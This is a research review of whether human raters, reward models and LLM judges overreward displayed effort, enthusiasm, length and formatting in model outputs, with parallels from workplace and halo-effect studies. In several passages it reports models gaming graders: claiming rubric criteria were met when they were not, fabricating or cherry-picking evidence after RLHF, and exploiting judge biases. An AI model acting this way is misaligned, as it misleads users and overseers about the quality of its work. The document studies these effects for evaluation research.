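# Do Graders Reward Displayed Effort and Enthusiasm over Quality in Model Outputs?

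## How model outputs are graded and what it means to overreward a signal

A grader overrewards displayed effort or enthusiasm when it gives a language model's answer a higher grade for showing them, even though the work in the answer is no better. Developers and buyers use grades to rank models, and developers also use them as rewards in training, which makes the kinds of answers that scored well more likely. A grader that favors cheerfulness or length will misplace some models on a leaderboard, and if its grades are used in training, it may also change how the next model writes.

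### Who grades, and in what format

A grader can be a person, a reward model or an LLM judge. The most visible grading by people happens on Arena, a public website where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site ranks models from these votes using the Bradley-Terry system, which gives each model a strength score. The gap between two models' scores predicts how often one beats the other. Companies also enter unreleased models under codenames. The site, then called LMArena, told voters that their preferences had already changed how models are trained and which ones get released.

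Human judgments are too expensive to collect for every output that a training run produces, so developers usually train a substitute. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) describes the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer collects human evaluations of outputs, trains a reward model to imitate them with a numerical score, and then optimises the policy (the model in training) to increase that score. This leaves a gap between what the developer wants, such as a correct program, and what a person with ten minutes to check it would approve, and another between that person's approval and the reward model's imitation of it. The reward model can also learn the mistakes that people regularly make in their evaluations.

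An LLM judge is a language model prompted with criteria and asked to score or compare outputs. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) cites an early finding that strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat. It also warns that judges that share a bias can agree with each other and still be wrong.

Any of these graders can compare two outputs or score one at a time. Arena's votes are comparisons. Single scores usually follow a rubric, a list of criteria that are often weighted. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes rubric-based training, in which an LLM judge, a reward model or an automatic checker scores the criteria and the system combines those scores into a reward. Comparisons are harder to use in training because a preference between two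 answers doesn't give either one its own score, a problem that *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) raises with pairwise judges. Rubrics are also used for ranking, and the scores can decide which model gets the next job. In the grading system that the software company Faros AI built and audited in *The effort halo*, one model writes a weighted checklist for each coding task and another scores the submitted code against it from 0 to 1.

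### The display signals

A display signal is a visible feature of an output that suggests effort or enthusiasm. The clearest example is a cheerful or admiring tone. When Arena sorted chatbot replies by tone, the "very positive" ones (extremely enthusiastic, highly encouraging) won 64% of their matchups against neutral ones.

Graders may reward length more than other text features. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 responses that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100. Among responses to the same prompt, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 5.56 more points, the strongest association of the twelve text features they measured. Lists and headings were associated with 1.93 more points. LLM judges may like formatting more than people do. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two human annotators chose the version with markdown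 (headings, bullets, bold type) over plain prose 57% of the time, while four of the five LLM judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The human figure is weak evidence because it comes from only two annotators and thirty pairs.

An output can also display the care that went into it, by mentioning double-checking or showing "thinking" before the reply. In the experiment in *Watching AI Think* (2026), a chatbot that showed emotionally supportive thinking seemed warmer to participants than one that showed no thinking, but ratings of the two chatbots' competence did not differ significantly.

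Claims of completeness go further, since they assert what the grader is supposed to check. *OPD Before RL* (2026) documents a policy that increasingly claimed to have satisfied the rubric as rubric training went on, even when the derivation or explanation the user had requested was missing. The LLM judge could still give such responses high scores.

Code can also display effort, through logging, error handling, comments and a tidy division into functions. Faros AI looked at patches (proposed code changes) that had passed none of their tests and found that one model's patches had an average score of 0.86 out of 1.

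### A definition at fixed quality

None of these numbers shows overrewarding yet, because a longer or tidier answer may simply be a better one. A small model of the grade makes the difference explicit:

grade = a + b(quality) + c(signal) + error

Here a is the grader's starting point, which is higher for a lenient grader than for a strict one, and b is how strongly the grade responds to the quality of the work. The coefficient c is the effect of the signal at fixed quality, and a grader overrewards a signal when c is above zero. The error term covers random variation from one grading to the next. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write an LLM judge's score in nearly the same form, as the sum of true reward, noise and a single term for all of the judge's biases.

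Quality has to be held fixed because the signal and quality can rise together. Suppose each extra unit of the signal comes, on average, with d extra units of quality. Someone who compares grades across ordinary answers without measuring quality will find that each extra unit of the signal goes with c + bd more points, which can be large even when c is zero. The 5.56 points for length have this problem, since Chen and colleagues controlled for the prompt, the model and other text features but had no measure of whether a response was right.

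Chatbot Arena's own correction for style, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, adds length and markdown to the Bradley-Terry regression as separate terms. With the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Li and colleagues caution that length may correlate with real quality, in which case the correction removes some credit that the longer answers had earned.

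A cleaner method is the counterfactual edit, which changes one feature of an output and leaves the rest alone. Across the models that Faros AI tested, the amount of logging correlated with score inflation at 0.71. But when the company added logging, error handling and comments to 149 failed Python patches without fixing the broken logic, the average score fell by 0.05. So c was slightly negative for those features combined, and something else in the code had inflated the scores.

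An invented example shows the method on a small scale. Someone asks what internal temperature makes a chicken breast safe to eat, and the grader sees one of these answers:

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Plain | 74 °C (165 °F). Measure it at the thickest part. |
| Effortful | I thought about this carefully and double-checked the figure. 74 °C (165 °F). Measure it at the thickest part. That covers everything you need. |
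| Enthusiastic | Great question, and well done for checking! 74 °C (165 °F). Measure it at the thickest part. Happy cooking! |

All three versions give the same figure and the same advice. Suppose the grader is scoring accuracy and usefulness, and over many repetitions it gives the plain version 7 out of 10, the effortful one 8 and the enthusiastic one 7.5. It is then adding a full point for displayed effort and half a point for displayed enthusiasm. If the model never double-checked anything, the effortful version's claim that it did is false, so that version's quality is a little lower and the overreward is more than a point.

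Changing a reply's tone while holding its content fixed is also harder than it looks. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, a help page on adjusting the chatbot's style, gives pairs of sample replies to a request for job interview tips. The less enthusiastic sample recommends practising answers and planning logistics, both of which the more enthusiastic one leaves out. A grader who preferred the calmer reply might be responding to its tone or to the extra advice, and we couldn't tell which from the grade alone.

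### Why a useful signal fails under training

A grader can have good reason to pay attention to signals. Chen and colleagues use psychology's lens model of judgment, in which a judge cannot observe a quality directly and infers it from cues. Graders of model outputs are often in that position. In the question-answering study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right, with a source passage that averaged about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), far more than most people can read in that time. If answers that look thorough are right more often, a grader who cannot check everything will make fewer mistakes by giving some weight to how thorough an answer looks. This may be the best the grader can do, but it still counts as overrewarding on the definition above, because two equally good answers get different grades.

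How well relying on a cue works depends on how often the cue misleads. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), AI judges compared answers to questions about images and relied heavily on which answer was more informative. That cue favored the wrong answer in 32% of cases, and the judges were more than 65% accurate. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that the cue misled half the time, accuracy dropped to slightly above guessing, which suggests the judges had been relying on little else.

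Training a model on its grades is one way to make a cue uninformative. Suppose 80% of thorough-looking answers are right, compared with 60% of plain ones, and a quarter of all answers look thorough, so 65% are right overall. Graders who have learned these rates have accurate expectations on average. A developer then trains the model on their grades. Because looking thorough is easier than being right, every answer looks thorough after training, but still only 65% are right. The graders still expect 80% of thorough-looking answers to be right, so they think the model has improved by 15 percentage points when its accuracy has not changed. Looking thorough also no longer helps anyone identify the right answers, because the wrong ones look thorough too.

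Wen and colleagues found a similar gap between approval and correctness in real models. After RLHF, human approval of the model's outputs rose by 14.3 percentage points on programming problems and by 6.0 or 9.4 points on question answering, depending on the reward model, while correctness barely changed. This matches the invented case only loosely, because their question-answering model had learned to cherry-pick or fabricate supporting evidence and their programming model wrote code that was harder to read. Looking thorough therefore explains at most part of the rise in approval.

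In a controlled experiment, Wang and colleagues added a bonus for one chosen feature to an LLM judge's score, trained a small model on the total, and recorded when it began to exploit the bonus. On an instruction-following dataset, certain favoured words were about as common in successful answers as in failed ones early in training (an odds ratio of 1.09), and the model began exploiting them around step 116. Self-praise was less common in successful answers (0.53), and exploitation began around step 478. The pattern is only suggestive, with six such runs across two datasets, but training seems to make a cue unreliable sooner when it is more closely associated with good work, and so when a grader has more reason to trust it.

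### Tone that people want

The main objection to the claim that graders overreward warmth and explanation is that users may want both for their own sake. If so, a grader who rewards them is judging quality correctly.

OpenAI lets users set ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm to more or less, and for someone who has chosen "more", a warm answer is a better answer. Length is also partly a matter of taste. In Chen and colleagues' data, at least 24% of participants asked at some point for longer or more detailed responses and at least 7% for shorter ones, and those who asked for shorter ones gave length less weight when rating other conversations. The benefit of warmth seems fairly specific, though. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) varied a chatbot's warmth and competence separately and found that competence had by far the larger effect on how useful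 people considered the chatbot, while warmth mainly made them feel closer to it.

The objection shows that c has no meaning until quality is defined. Tone can be part of quality when graders are asked which answer a person would rather receive, so preferring the warm version is not a mistake, but tone should not affect the grade when they are asked whether the answer is correct. Arena's single overall vote mixes the two questions, so the 64% win rate for very positive replies could reflect taste, error or both.

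People sometimes mistake a warm tone for correctness. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. The chatbot was warm for some people and neutral for others, and everyone could search the web. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often. Their task was to find the right option, so liking a friendly chatbot cannot justify agreeing with it more.

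Taste is an even weaker justification for a reward model's choices, because the model does not benefit from warmth and is only supposed to predict what people prefer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested such models on pairs of answers designed to isolate features such as verbosity. The models' choices went against the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

Graders may be wrong to mark answers down just for being warm, because researchers disagree about how much warmth itself causes errors. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) report that training chatbots to sound warmer made them up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue that the training data caused much of the decline. When they trained a Llama model on ordinary chat conversations with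 the tone unchanged, its score on arithmetic word problems fell from 0.39 to 0.25, but when they used warm rewrites of the same conversations, it scored 0.41.

Training for warmth also lowered honesty scores in their experiments. In a second round, with training examples closer to the test tasks, the same model's score on an honesty test fell from 0.50 to 0.27 when every example was warm, but only to 0.42 when the tone suited the subject. The harm from warmth thus depends on how a developer trains for it and where the model uses it, so a grader still has to check whether a particular warm answer is correct.

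## What workplace studies predict about effort, enthusiasm and ratings

A supervisor sees only some of an employee's work and a job interviewer sees almost none, so both judge partly by how the person comes across. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how much these impressions affect ratings. Their findings suggest which displays of effort or enthusiasm should win credit from graders of model outputs, and when, although several well-known effects are small or hard to replicate.

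### Ingratiation, self-promotion and exemplification

Impression management is behaviour meant to shape how others see us. *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings* (Peck and Levashina, 2017) counts both honest and deceptive behaviour, whether deliberate or unconscious. An employee who tells the boss about an achievement is managing an impression even if the achievement is real. This broad definition is easier to apply to language models, since an answer can contain flattery or a boast about its own thoroughness whether or not models have intentions.

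Three tactics matter most for effort and enthusiasm. Employees use ingratiation to be liked. Toward a manager, it consists mostly of flattery, agreement and doing what the manager likes, according to *The double-edged sword effect of employee impression management and counterproductive work behavior* (Ni, Li and colleagues, 2023). Employees use self-promotion to seem competent, talking up their abilities, experience and achievements. They use exemplification to seem dedicated. *Are self-sacrificing employees liked by their supervisor?* (Bande, Kimura and colleagues, 2023) gives as examples working extra hours, taking shorter breaks, putting in extra effort and displaying enthusiasm for one's duties.

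The invented answers about cooking chicken contain rough equivalents of all three. "Great question" flatters the user, "That covers everything you need" promotes the answer, and "I thought about this carefully and double-checked the figure" displays hard work.

Any of these tactics can backfire. Ni and colleagues note that a manager may see a self-promoter as conceited and an ingratiator as a sycophant. An exemplifier who seems insincere can provoke dislike, so the workplace literature doesn't predict that more display always earns a higher grade.

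### Interviews and job ratings

Peck and Levashina combined 18 articles published between 1990 and 2015, with 42 effect sizes and 8,635 people. They sorted tactics into self-focused ones, such as self-promotion and exemplification, and other-focused ones, such as ingratiation. The correlations below are corrected for unreliable measurement, and the brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Tactics | Interview ratings | Job performance ratings |
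|---|---|---|
| Self-focused | 0.24 (0.13 to 0.35) | 0.18 (−0.04 to 0.39) |
| Other-focused | 0.17 (0.08 to 0.26) | 0.25 (0.23 to 0.28) |

Self-focused tactics thus do better in interviews, while other-focused tactics do better in job ratings. Peck and Levashina explain this by what the rater already knows. An interviewer has just met the candidate and has little to check a boast against. A supervisor has watched the employee for months and may find the same boast unbelievable or tiresome, but has also had time to grow fond of someone agreeable.

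The pattern is less certain than the explanation suggests. The two intervals for self-focused tactics overlap almost completely, and the job-rating figure is based on only 730 people. The narrow interval for other-focused tactics in job ratings comes mostly from one sample of 3,725 people, about nine tenths of the total, although the three smaller samples give a similar correlation (0.28). Even a correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in ratings. An earlier meta-analysis by Barrick and colleagues found a correlation for impression management of 0.47 in interviews and 0.15 in job performance, so the size of the interview effect depends heavily on which studies and behaviours one counts.

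A more serious problem here is that these correlations don't hold quality fixed. Good employees have more to boast about, and people who care about their work may both do it better and look keener. *The Illusion of Competence* (Dunnion, Gbadamosi and Francis-Smythe, 2024) notes that research on impression management has generally ignored how well the people using it perform. In the earlier model of grades, the studies therefore estimate something like c + bd rather than c alone.

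Parnell and Singer developed the Organisational Charlatan Scale, which contains statements such as "It's more important to look busy than to be busy." They found that scores correlated with management evaluations. But the scale measures attitudes, and someone who thinks looking busy is important may still be good at the job. Dunnion and colleagues report that its reliability in two later studies was 0.62 and 0.65, below the usual minimum of 0.70.

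### Looking dedicated

The meta-analysis provides little evidence about exemplification itself, because it pooled exemplification with other self-focused tactics, including intimidation. Bande and colleagues studied exemplification separately. They asked 206 salespeople in north-west Spain how likely they were to engage in self-sacrificing behaviour, and asked their 104 supervisors how much they liked each salesperson and how well he or she performed.

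Supervisors liked salespeople who reported more exemplification slightly less (a correlation of −0.15), but exemplification had no direct effect on performance ratings. Liking and performance ratings were strongly correlated (0.65), either because supervisors like good performers or because liking influenced the ratings, which would be a halo effect. Among salespeople with low emotional intelligence (skill at reading and managing emotions), each additional point of exemplification on a seven-point scale was associated, through lower liking, with a performance rating about 0.29 points lower. Those with high emotional intelligence showed no such loss, but no reliable gain either.

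This is evidence, though not very strong, against the simple prediction that looking dedicated helps employees. The salespeople reported their own behaviour, which their supervisors may not have noticed. Most reported little of it, with an average of about 2.5 out of 7. The survey also took place at one time, so it can't establish the direction of cause, and a salesperson might start staying late because his boss dislikes him.

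Studies of visible presence come closer to what a supervisor sees. Bande and colleagues quote a senior executive who could have done the job in fewer hours but stayed late because "Being visible is a way of drawing attention to yourself." In *How Passive 'Face Time' Affects Perceptions of Employees* (2010), Kimberly Elsbach, Daniel Cable and Jeffrey Sherman studied passive face time, which is being seen at work by people who don't know what you are doing or how well. The managers they interviewed tended to think of colleagues they saw during normal hours as responsible and dependable, and of colleagues they saw in the evening or at weekends as committed and dedicated. An experiment suggested that observers draw such conclusions without setting out to judge anyone.

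Those are conclusions about character, and a manager could think someone dedicated without rating their work more highly. Erin Reid's 2015 study of a consulting firm, *Embracing, Passing, Revealing, and the Ideal Worker Image*, does include performance ratings. The firm expected its consultants to be available at all hours, and some were. Others quietly arranged lighter schedules, for example by finding local clients, and let colleagues assume they worked as hard as everyone else. Still others openly asked for lighter schedules. The firm rated the consultants who passed as devoted about as highly as those who really were, and it penalised those who had asked openly.

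The informative comparison is between people who cut their hours quietly and those who did so openly, because both groups worked less but differed in how visible the cut was. But these people chose their own strategy. Those who cut their hours unnoticed may have been unusually efficient, in which case their good ratings were partly deserved.

### The effort heuristic

Unlike these field studies, experiments can show people the same work and vary how much effort they are told it took. Justin Kruger and colleagues did this in *The Effort Heuristic* (2004). The effort heuristic is their term for judging the quality of work by how much effort seems to have gone into it.

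In the first experiment, everyone read the same poem, but some participants were told that the poet had spent 4 hours on it and others 18. The 18-hour group rated the poem more highly and thought a magazine would pay more for it. In the second experiment, participants judged two paintings by the same artist. Half were told that the first had taken 4 hours and the second 26, and the other half were told the reverse. People tended to prefer whichever painting had supposedly taken longer. The third experiment used pictures of medieval arms and armour, and participants were told that the last piece had taken the blacksmith either 15 or 110 hours. The longer time again raised ratings, and did so more when the picture was blurry.

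These experiments are close to counterfactual edits, since the poem is word for word the same in both conditions. They would be good evidence that c is above zero if they replicated reliably, but the replication record is mixed. Ziano and colleagues repeated the first two experiments in 2023. According to *The effort heuristic*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, the result for paintings held up in a sample from the crowdwork site MTurk, but the result for the poem did not. A revised version of the poem experiment, run on another site, gave mixed results.

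One reason may be that people have more than one theory about where good work comes from. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, led some participants to think that good art takes effort and others to think that it takes talent. Only the first group inferred high quality from high effort. In one version that mentioned neither theory, asking about the artist's talent before asking about quality was enough to change this inference. The inference therefore depends on small features of the grading task, including the order of the questions.

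Knowing that someone worked hard can even lower ratings of their work. *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which undergraduates rated the creativity of twenty drawings. The drawings were examples of "little-c" creativity, meaning everyday creativity rather than professional accomplishment. Students rated drawings lower when told that the maker had worked hard on them. Zhang and colleagues suggest an explanation similar to Cho and Schwarz's, that effort brings different beliefs about creativity to mind depending on the level of the work. An amateur who labours over a simple sketch may seem to lack talent.

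People also misjudge their own work this way. In an experiment in *Work More, Then Feel More*, participants who had to put more effort into an advertising slogan thought their slogans were better, but independent judges saw no difference.

People may reward effort because they admire it, as well as because they take it as a sign of quality. In eight studies with 5,502 participants, *The moralization of effort* (Celniker et al., 2023) found that people considered those who exerted more effort morally better, and in most of the studies paid them more, even when the effort added nothing to the product. The pattern also appeared in South Korea and France, and *Is it Worth the Hustle?* reports replicating one of the studies in Germany and Mexico. This finding looks more robust than the effort heuristic. It also makes the bias harder to correct, because telling graders that the effort made no difference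 to the result would not remove a reward they give for the effort itself.

### Enthusiasm in lectures and pitches

The best-known study of enthusiasm and ratings is *The Doctor Fox Lecture*, published in 1973 by Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly. An actor, introduced as an expert called Dr. Fox, lectured to professional educators about mathematical game theory and the training of physicians. He was charming and funny, but the researchers had coached him to fill the talk with contradictions, invented words and remarks that didn't follow from one another. The 55 people who heard him live or on film gave mostly favourable ratings.

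The hoax shows that an audience can approve of an empty lecture, but it had no dull version for comparison, so it can't show how much of the approval came from the delivery. Later experiments varied expressiveness and content separately and tested what students had learned. *Educational Seduction*, a 1982 review of these experiments by Abrami, Leventhal and Perry, found that expressive delivery raised ratings substantially and test scores only a little, while richer content mainly raised test scores. This is close to a direct measurement of overrewarding, but not quite one, because holding students' attention is part of a lecturer's job and the small gain in test scores is a real benefit.

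The effect also depends on whether students have a reason to care about the content. In 1982, Herbert Marsh and John Ware reanalysed data from one of these experiments. When students knew before the lecture that they would be rewarded for correct answers on a test, expressiveness raised only their ratings of the lecturer's enthusiasm, the one rating it should raise. Without the incentive, it also raised their ratings of other qualities.

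In a 2009 paper on business plan presentations, Chen, Yao and Kotha distinguished an entrepreneur's passion, shown in face, voice and gesture, from preparedness, shown in how well the entrepreneur had thought the plan through. In both a laboratory experiment and a field study with venture capitalists, preparedness made a decision to fund more likely, but passion did not. Mitteness, Sudek and Cardon found in 2012 that angel investors, who invest their own money, did give higher evaluations to entrepreneurs they considered passionate. That may not have been a mistake, since an investor is partly betting on whether the founder will persist.

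### When display should matter most

The credit that a careful grader gives for display depends on how hard the work is to check, and a small calculation shows how much. Suppose that an answer with signal s has an average quality of m + ds, where d is again the extra quality per unit of signal, and that quality varies around this average with variance v. The grader inspects the answer and gets a reading of its quality that is right on average but has an error with variance n. If both kinds of variation follow a normal distribution, the best estimate of quality is a weighted average:

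estimate = w(reading) + (1 − w)(m + ds), where w = v/(v + n)

If quality stays fixed and the signal rises by one unit, the estimate rises by (1 − w)d, which equals dn/(v + n). A careful grader would have this value of c. If d is 0.5 and v is 4, a grader who can easily check a single fact (n = 1) gives 0.1 points per unit of signal, while one who skims a long technical report (n = 12) gives 0.375.

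The formula predicts that display matters most when quality is hard to observe, and Kruger's result with blurry pictures of armour fits that prediction. The formula also explains how effort could lower ratings in the study by Zhang and colleagues. If graders believe that d is negative for amateur drawings, c will be negative too. The value of c depends on the grader's belief about d, which may be wrong, and which Cho and Schwarz could change with a hint.

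Displayed effort and enthusiasm should matter more when standards are vague, since a grader with no stated criterion may reward whatever is easiest to see. The workplace evidence for this is thinner than one might expect. In an earlier meta-analysis that Peck and Levashina cite, self-promotion still had a correlation of 0.26 with ratings in structured interviews, where the questions and scoring are largely set in advance. That is no lower than Peck and Levashina's own figure for self-focused tactics in interviews generally. Clear questions may not help much if the interviewer cannot check the claims in the answers.

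Inexpert or hurried graders should have noisier readings, and so a larger n. But in Kruger's second experiment, self-described art experts relied on stated hours as much as novices did. Self-description is a weak test of expertise, and even a real expert may have no better way to grade an abstract painting. The evidence on hurry is indirect. Peck and Levashina found that impression management correlated with ratings at 0.27 when the interviewer gave the rating, and at 0.11, not reliably different from zero, when an observer did. They suggest that interviewers are too busy asking questions, keeping up a conversation and forming a judgment to separate the tactics from the substance. Interviewers are also the people being flattered, which would explain the same result without workload being a factor.

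The last condition is that nobody checks the rating. Graders who must answer for a decision have a reason to look harder at the work, which reduces n. Peck and Levashina expected impression management to work better in laboratory studies, where no one gets a job, than in real interviews. This held for self-focused tactics, with correlations of 0.28 in the laboratory and 0.16 in interviews, but not for other-focused tactics, with 0.15 and 0.20. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases, and real interviews differ from laboratory ones in many ways besides accountability. The incentive result in Marsh and Ware's reanalysis is more direct evidence, because there the researchers changed the stakes themselves. Together these results suggest that accountability reduces the effect of unsupported claims and a lively manner more than the effect of being likeable.

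### Where the analogy is weak

At work, much of the benefit of ingratiation seems to come from liking that builds up over months. An LLM judge reads one answer and has no ongoing relationship with its author, so there is no reason to expect the same mechanism. It also has no career to protect and gains nothing from the author's loyalty or gratitude. LLM judges and reward models could still favour flattery because they learned from human text and human preferences in which friendly answers did well. That learned preference could be weaker or stronger than the human one.

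The moral value of effort is also doubtful when the author is a model. Someone who pays a hard-working person extra is rewarding character, and many people don't think a chatbot has any. People may not believe a model's claims of effort either. The review *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* considers the possibility that people assume by default that AI works quickly, which would leave little effort to admire. Showing the process can still make people value work involving AI more. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), videos of the process and records of the time spent strongly influenced how people valued both human and AI-assisted art. The study measured stated valuations, not purchases, and AI-assisted art still involves a human whose effort people can admire.

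Real effort can also mean something different in a model than in an employee. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from real scientific requests to AI agents, found that quality correlated with two measures of effort across all runs: the number of tool calls (0.27) and time taken (0.33). When runs of the same model were compared, however, those with more turns tended to score lower for seven of the nine models, apparently because a long run usually meant that the agent was stuck. So d can be positive for a grader comparing different models and negative for one comparing several attempts by the same model, which is the comparison many training methods make. Runs without any tool errors also scored lower on average (5.95) than runs with an error rate of up to 5% (7.47).

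Displaying effort or enthusiasm is harder for people than for models. Ni and colleagues had 121 bank employees keep work diaries for ten days, and found that self-promotion and ingratiation used up self-control. Staying at the office until ten at night takes a whole evening, whereas a model can say it double-checked its work in a few tokens. Models therefore face almost none of the natural limits on human display, so the signal should be less informative when it comes from a model.

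Graders of model outputs usually know nothing about the author's record, so they are more like interviewers than supervisors. This is a reason to prefer the interview figures, where self-focused tactics did somewhat better. Graders also differ in whether the display is aimed at them. A voter on Arena wrote the prompt and receives the compliment, while a hired annotator or an LLM judge reads a compliment meant for someone else, like the observers in the interview studies.

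### Predictions for graders of model outputs

The table lists what these findings predict about grades for outputs of equal quality. The strength column shows how strong the workplace evidence is, and each prediction is less certain than the finding behind it.

| Signal | Workplace finding | Strength | Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims of competence or completeness | Self-focused tactics correlate with interview ratings at 0.24 (Peck and Levashina) | Moderate; quality not held fixed | An unsupported claim that the work is complete raises the grade | Adding the claim to unchanged work leaves grades the same or lowers them |
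| Praise and agreement | Other-focused tactics correlate with job ratings at 0.25 and interview ratings at 0.17 | Moderate for people; the mechanism may be absent in LLM judges | Praise sways users grading their own conversations more than annotators or LLM judges | Annotators or LLM judges add as much for praise as the users do |
| Statements about effort, such as double-checking | The same work gets higher ratings with more stated hours, but replications are mixed and the effect can reverse | Weak to moderate | The bonus is small and changes with the wording of the grading task | A large bonus that stays the same under instructions stressing effort and instructions stressing talent |
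| Visible activity, such as long records of steps taken | People seen at work late seem dedicated; consultants who hid lighter schedules kept good ratings | Suggestive | Visible activity raises grades for diligence more than grades for correctness | Grades for correctness rise as much as grades for diligence |
| Enthusiastic delivery | Expressive lecturers get higher ratings, but much less so when students have a stake in the content; venture capitalists funded preparedness | Fairly strong for lectures, mixed for investors | Enthusiasm raises overall grades when nothing depends on them, and mainly grades for tone when graders must answer for accuracy | Enthusiasm raises accuracy grades equally with and without accountability |
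| Any signal that graders associate with quality | Stated hours mattered more when the picture was blurry | Moderate; one experiment, supported by theory | The bonus grows as the work becomes harder to check | The bonus is as large for a single checkable fact as for a long technical report |

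## How a general impression spreads across separate ratings

Many rubrics ask for separate grades on accuracy, completeness and tone. But when people rate other people, they tend to let a general impression, or a strong view of one trait, influence their ratings of other traits, which psychologists call the halo effect. If graders of model outputs do the same, a cheerful answer could gain on accuracy and completeness as well as tone, and a developer who didn't care about tone couldn't remove its influence by giving the tone grade no weight.

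Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920, in a paper on how army officers rated their men. According to the textbook *Procedures in employment psychology*, one judge's intelligence ratings of 137 aviation cadets correlated at 0.58 with his ratings of their leadership, 0.64 with character and 0.51 with physique. Thorndike thought that correlations like these were too high and too even to reflect the men's actual qualities. It is hard to believe that intelligence goes with a good build almost as closely as with leadership, though clever cadets may be slightly fitter than others. He concluded that the officers thought of each man as generally good or generally inferior, and that this impression influenced every rating.

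### The instructor with two manners

Thorndike's argument depends on a guess about how closely the traits are actually correlated. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) point out that correlations can't show that one rating influenced another, since pleasant people may really be better looking on average, so they ran an experiment.

In one experiment, 118 students watched a seven-minute interview with a Belgian psychology instructor who spoke English with a strong accent. Half saw him act warm, respectful of his students and enthusiastic about his subject. The others saw him act cold, distrustful and rigid. Students rated how much they liked him on an eight-point scale, and the average was 5.48 for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one. Most students in the warm group found his looks and mannerisms appealing, while most in the cold group found them irritating. The warm group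 split about evenly on his accent, but the cold group overwhelmingly disliked it.

To check whether he had smiled more when he was being warm, Nisbett and Wilson showed both versions to another 34 students without the sound. Their ratings of his looks and mannerisms barely differed between the two. The silent test couldn't rule out a softer accent in the warm interview, so the result for accent is a little less secure.

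Most of the students who were asked whether their liking for the instructor had affected their other ratings said that it had not. Those who had seen the cold version wrongly believed that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. Asking human graders is therefore a poor way to find out whether an answer's tone influenced their accuracy scores.

The appeal of an accent, unlike the accuracy of an answer, is a matter of feeling. A 1974 experiment by Landy and Sigall is closer to grading. Male students scored an essay from 1 to 9 after seeing a photograph of its supposed author. A well-written essay averaged 6.7 when the woman in the photograph was attractive and 5.9 when she was not, and the gap was larger for a poor essay. The students had the whole text and could have judged it on its own.

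### How much of the correlation is error

Grades for different criteria should correlate to some extent, even from a perfect grader, because the same ability often makes a model's answer both accurate and complete. In a 1981 review, William Cooper called the real part of the correlation "true halo" and the part that the rater adds "illusory halo", and the two are hard to tell apart.

Murphy and Reynolds (1988), in *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, tested whether ratings correlate more when the traits themselves do. They had people rate sets of videotapes in which the true correlations varied widely. The correlations between ratings changed only a little, and only extreme differences in the tapes changed them reliably.

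Some studies found "negative halo error", meaning that the ratings correlated less than the traits did. *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* reanalyses data from two of them and argues that this can happen when raters have a halo but are also inaccurate. For example, suppose accuracy and completeness each have a variance of 1 and a true correlation of 0.6, and a grader scores each with an independent error of variance 1. The errors lower the correlation between the scores to 0.30. If the grader also adds the same general impression to both scores, with a variance of 0.5 and no relation to either quality, the correlation rises to 0.44 (1.1 divided by 2.5). Because this is still below the true 0.6, anyone who compares the two correlations will conclude that the grader has no halo.

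In *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993), Murphy, Jako and Anhalt concluded that every major part of the standard view of halo was wrong or problematic, including the assumptions that it is common and harmful. They proposed a moratorium on using measures of halo as outcomes in applied research, because nobody had found a good way to separate true halo from illusory halo. A high correlation between a grader's accuracy and tone scores is therefore weak evidence of bias. This doesn't undermine Nisbett and Wilson's result, because they changed the instructor's manner rather than relying on a correlation.

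### Residual halo

A partial solution is to remove the correlation that real differences in quality would produce and look at what remains. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, did this for LLM judges that graded student essays. The method starts from a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, which here takes the form

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τ_k

P_k is the probability that a judge gives an essay score category k on some criterion, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the category just below. The essay's overall quality is θ, the judge's severity is α and the criterion's difficulty is δ. The term ρ accounts for differences between repeated scorings, and τ_k accounts for how hard it is to reach category k.

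The fitted model gives an expected score for each judge, essay and criterion. The standardised residual is the actual score minus the expected score, divided by the amount of variation the model predicts. For each judge, the residuals for every pair of criteria are correlated across essays, and the average of these correlations is the judge's residual halo.

For example, suppose the model predicts that a strict judge will give two middling essays 80 points each for grammar and 80 for argument. If the judge gives the first essay 120 for both and the second 40 for both, the residuals move together, which suggests halo. If the judge gives the first essay 120 for grammar and 40 for argument, and the second 40 for grammar and 120 for argument, the residuals move in opposite directions and show no sign of halo.

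Residual halo also includes some things that aren't errors. The model gives each essay a single overall quality, so if good grammar and good vocabulary occur together more often than overall quality explains, the excess counts as halo. A rater's defensible opinion that an essay is better than the other raters thought also counts as halo.

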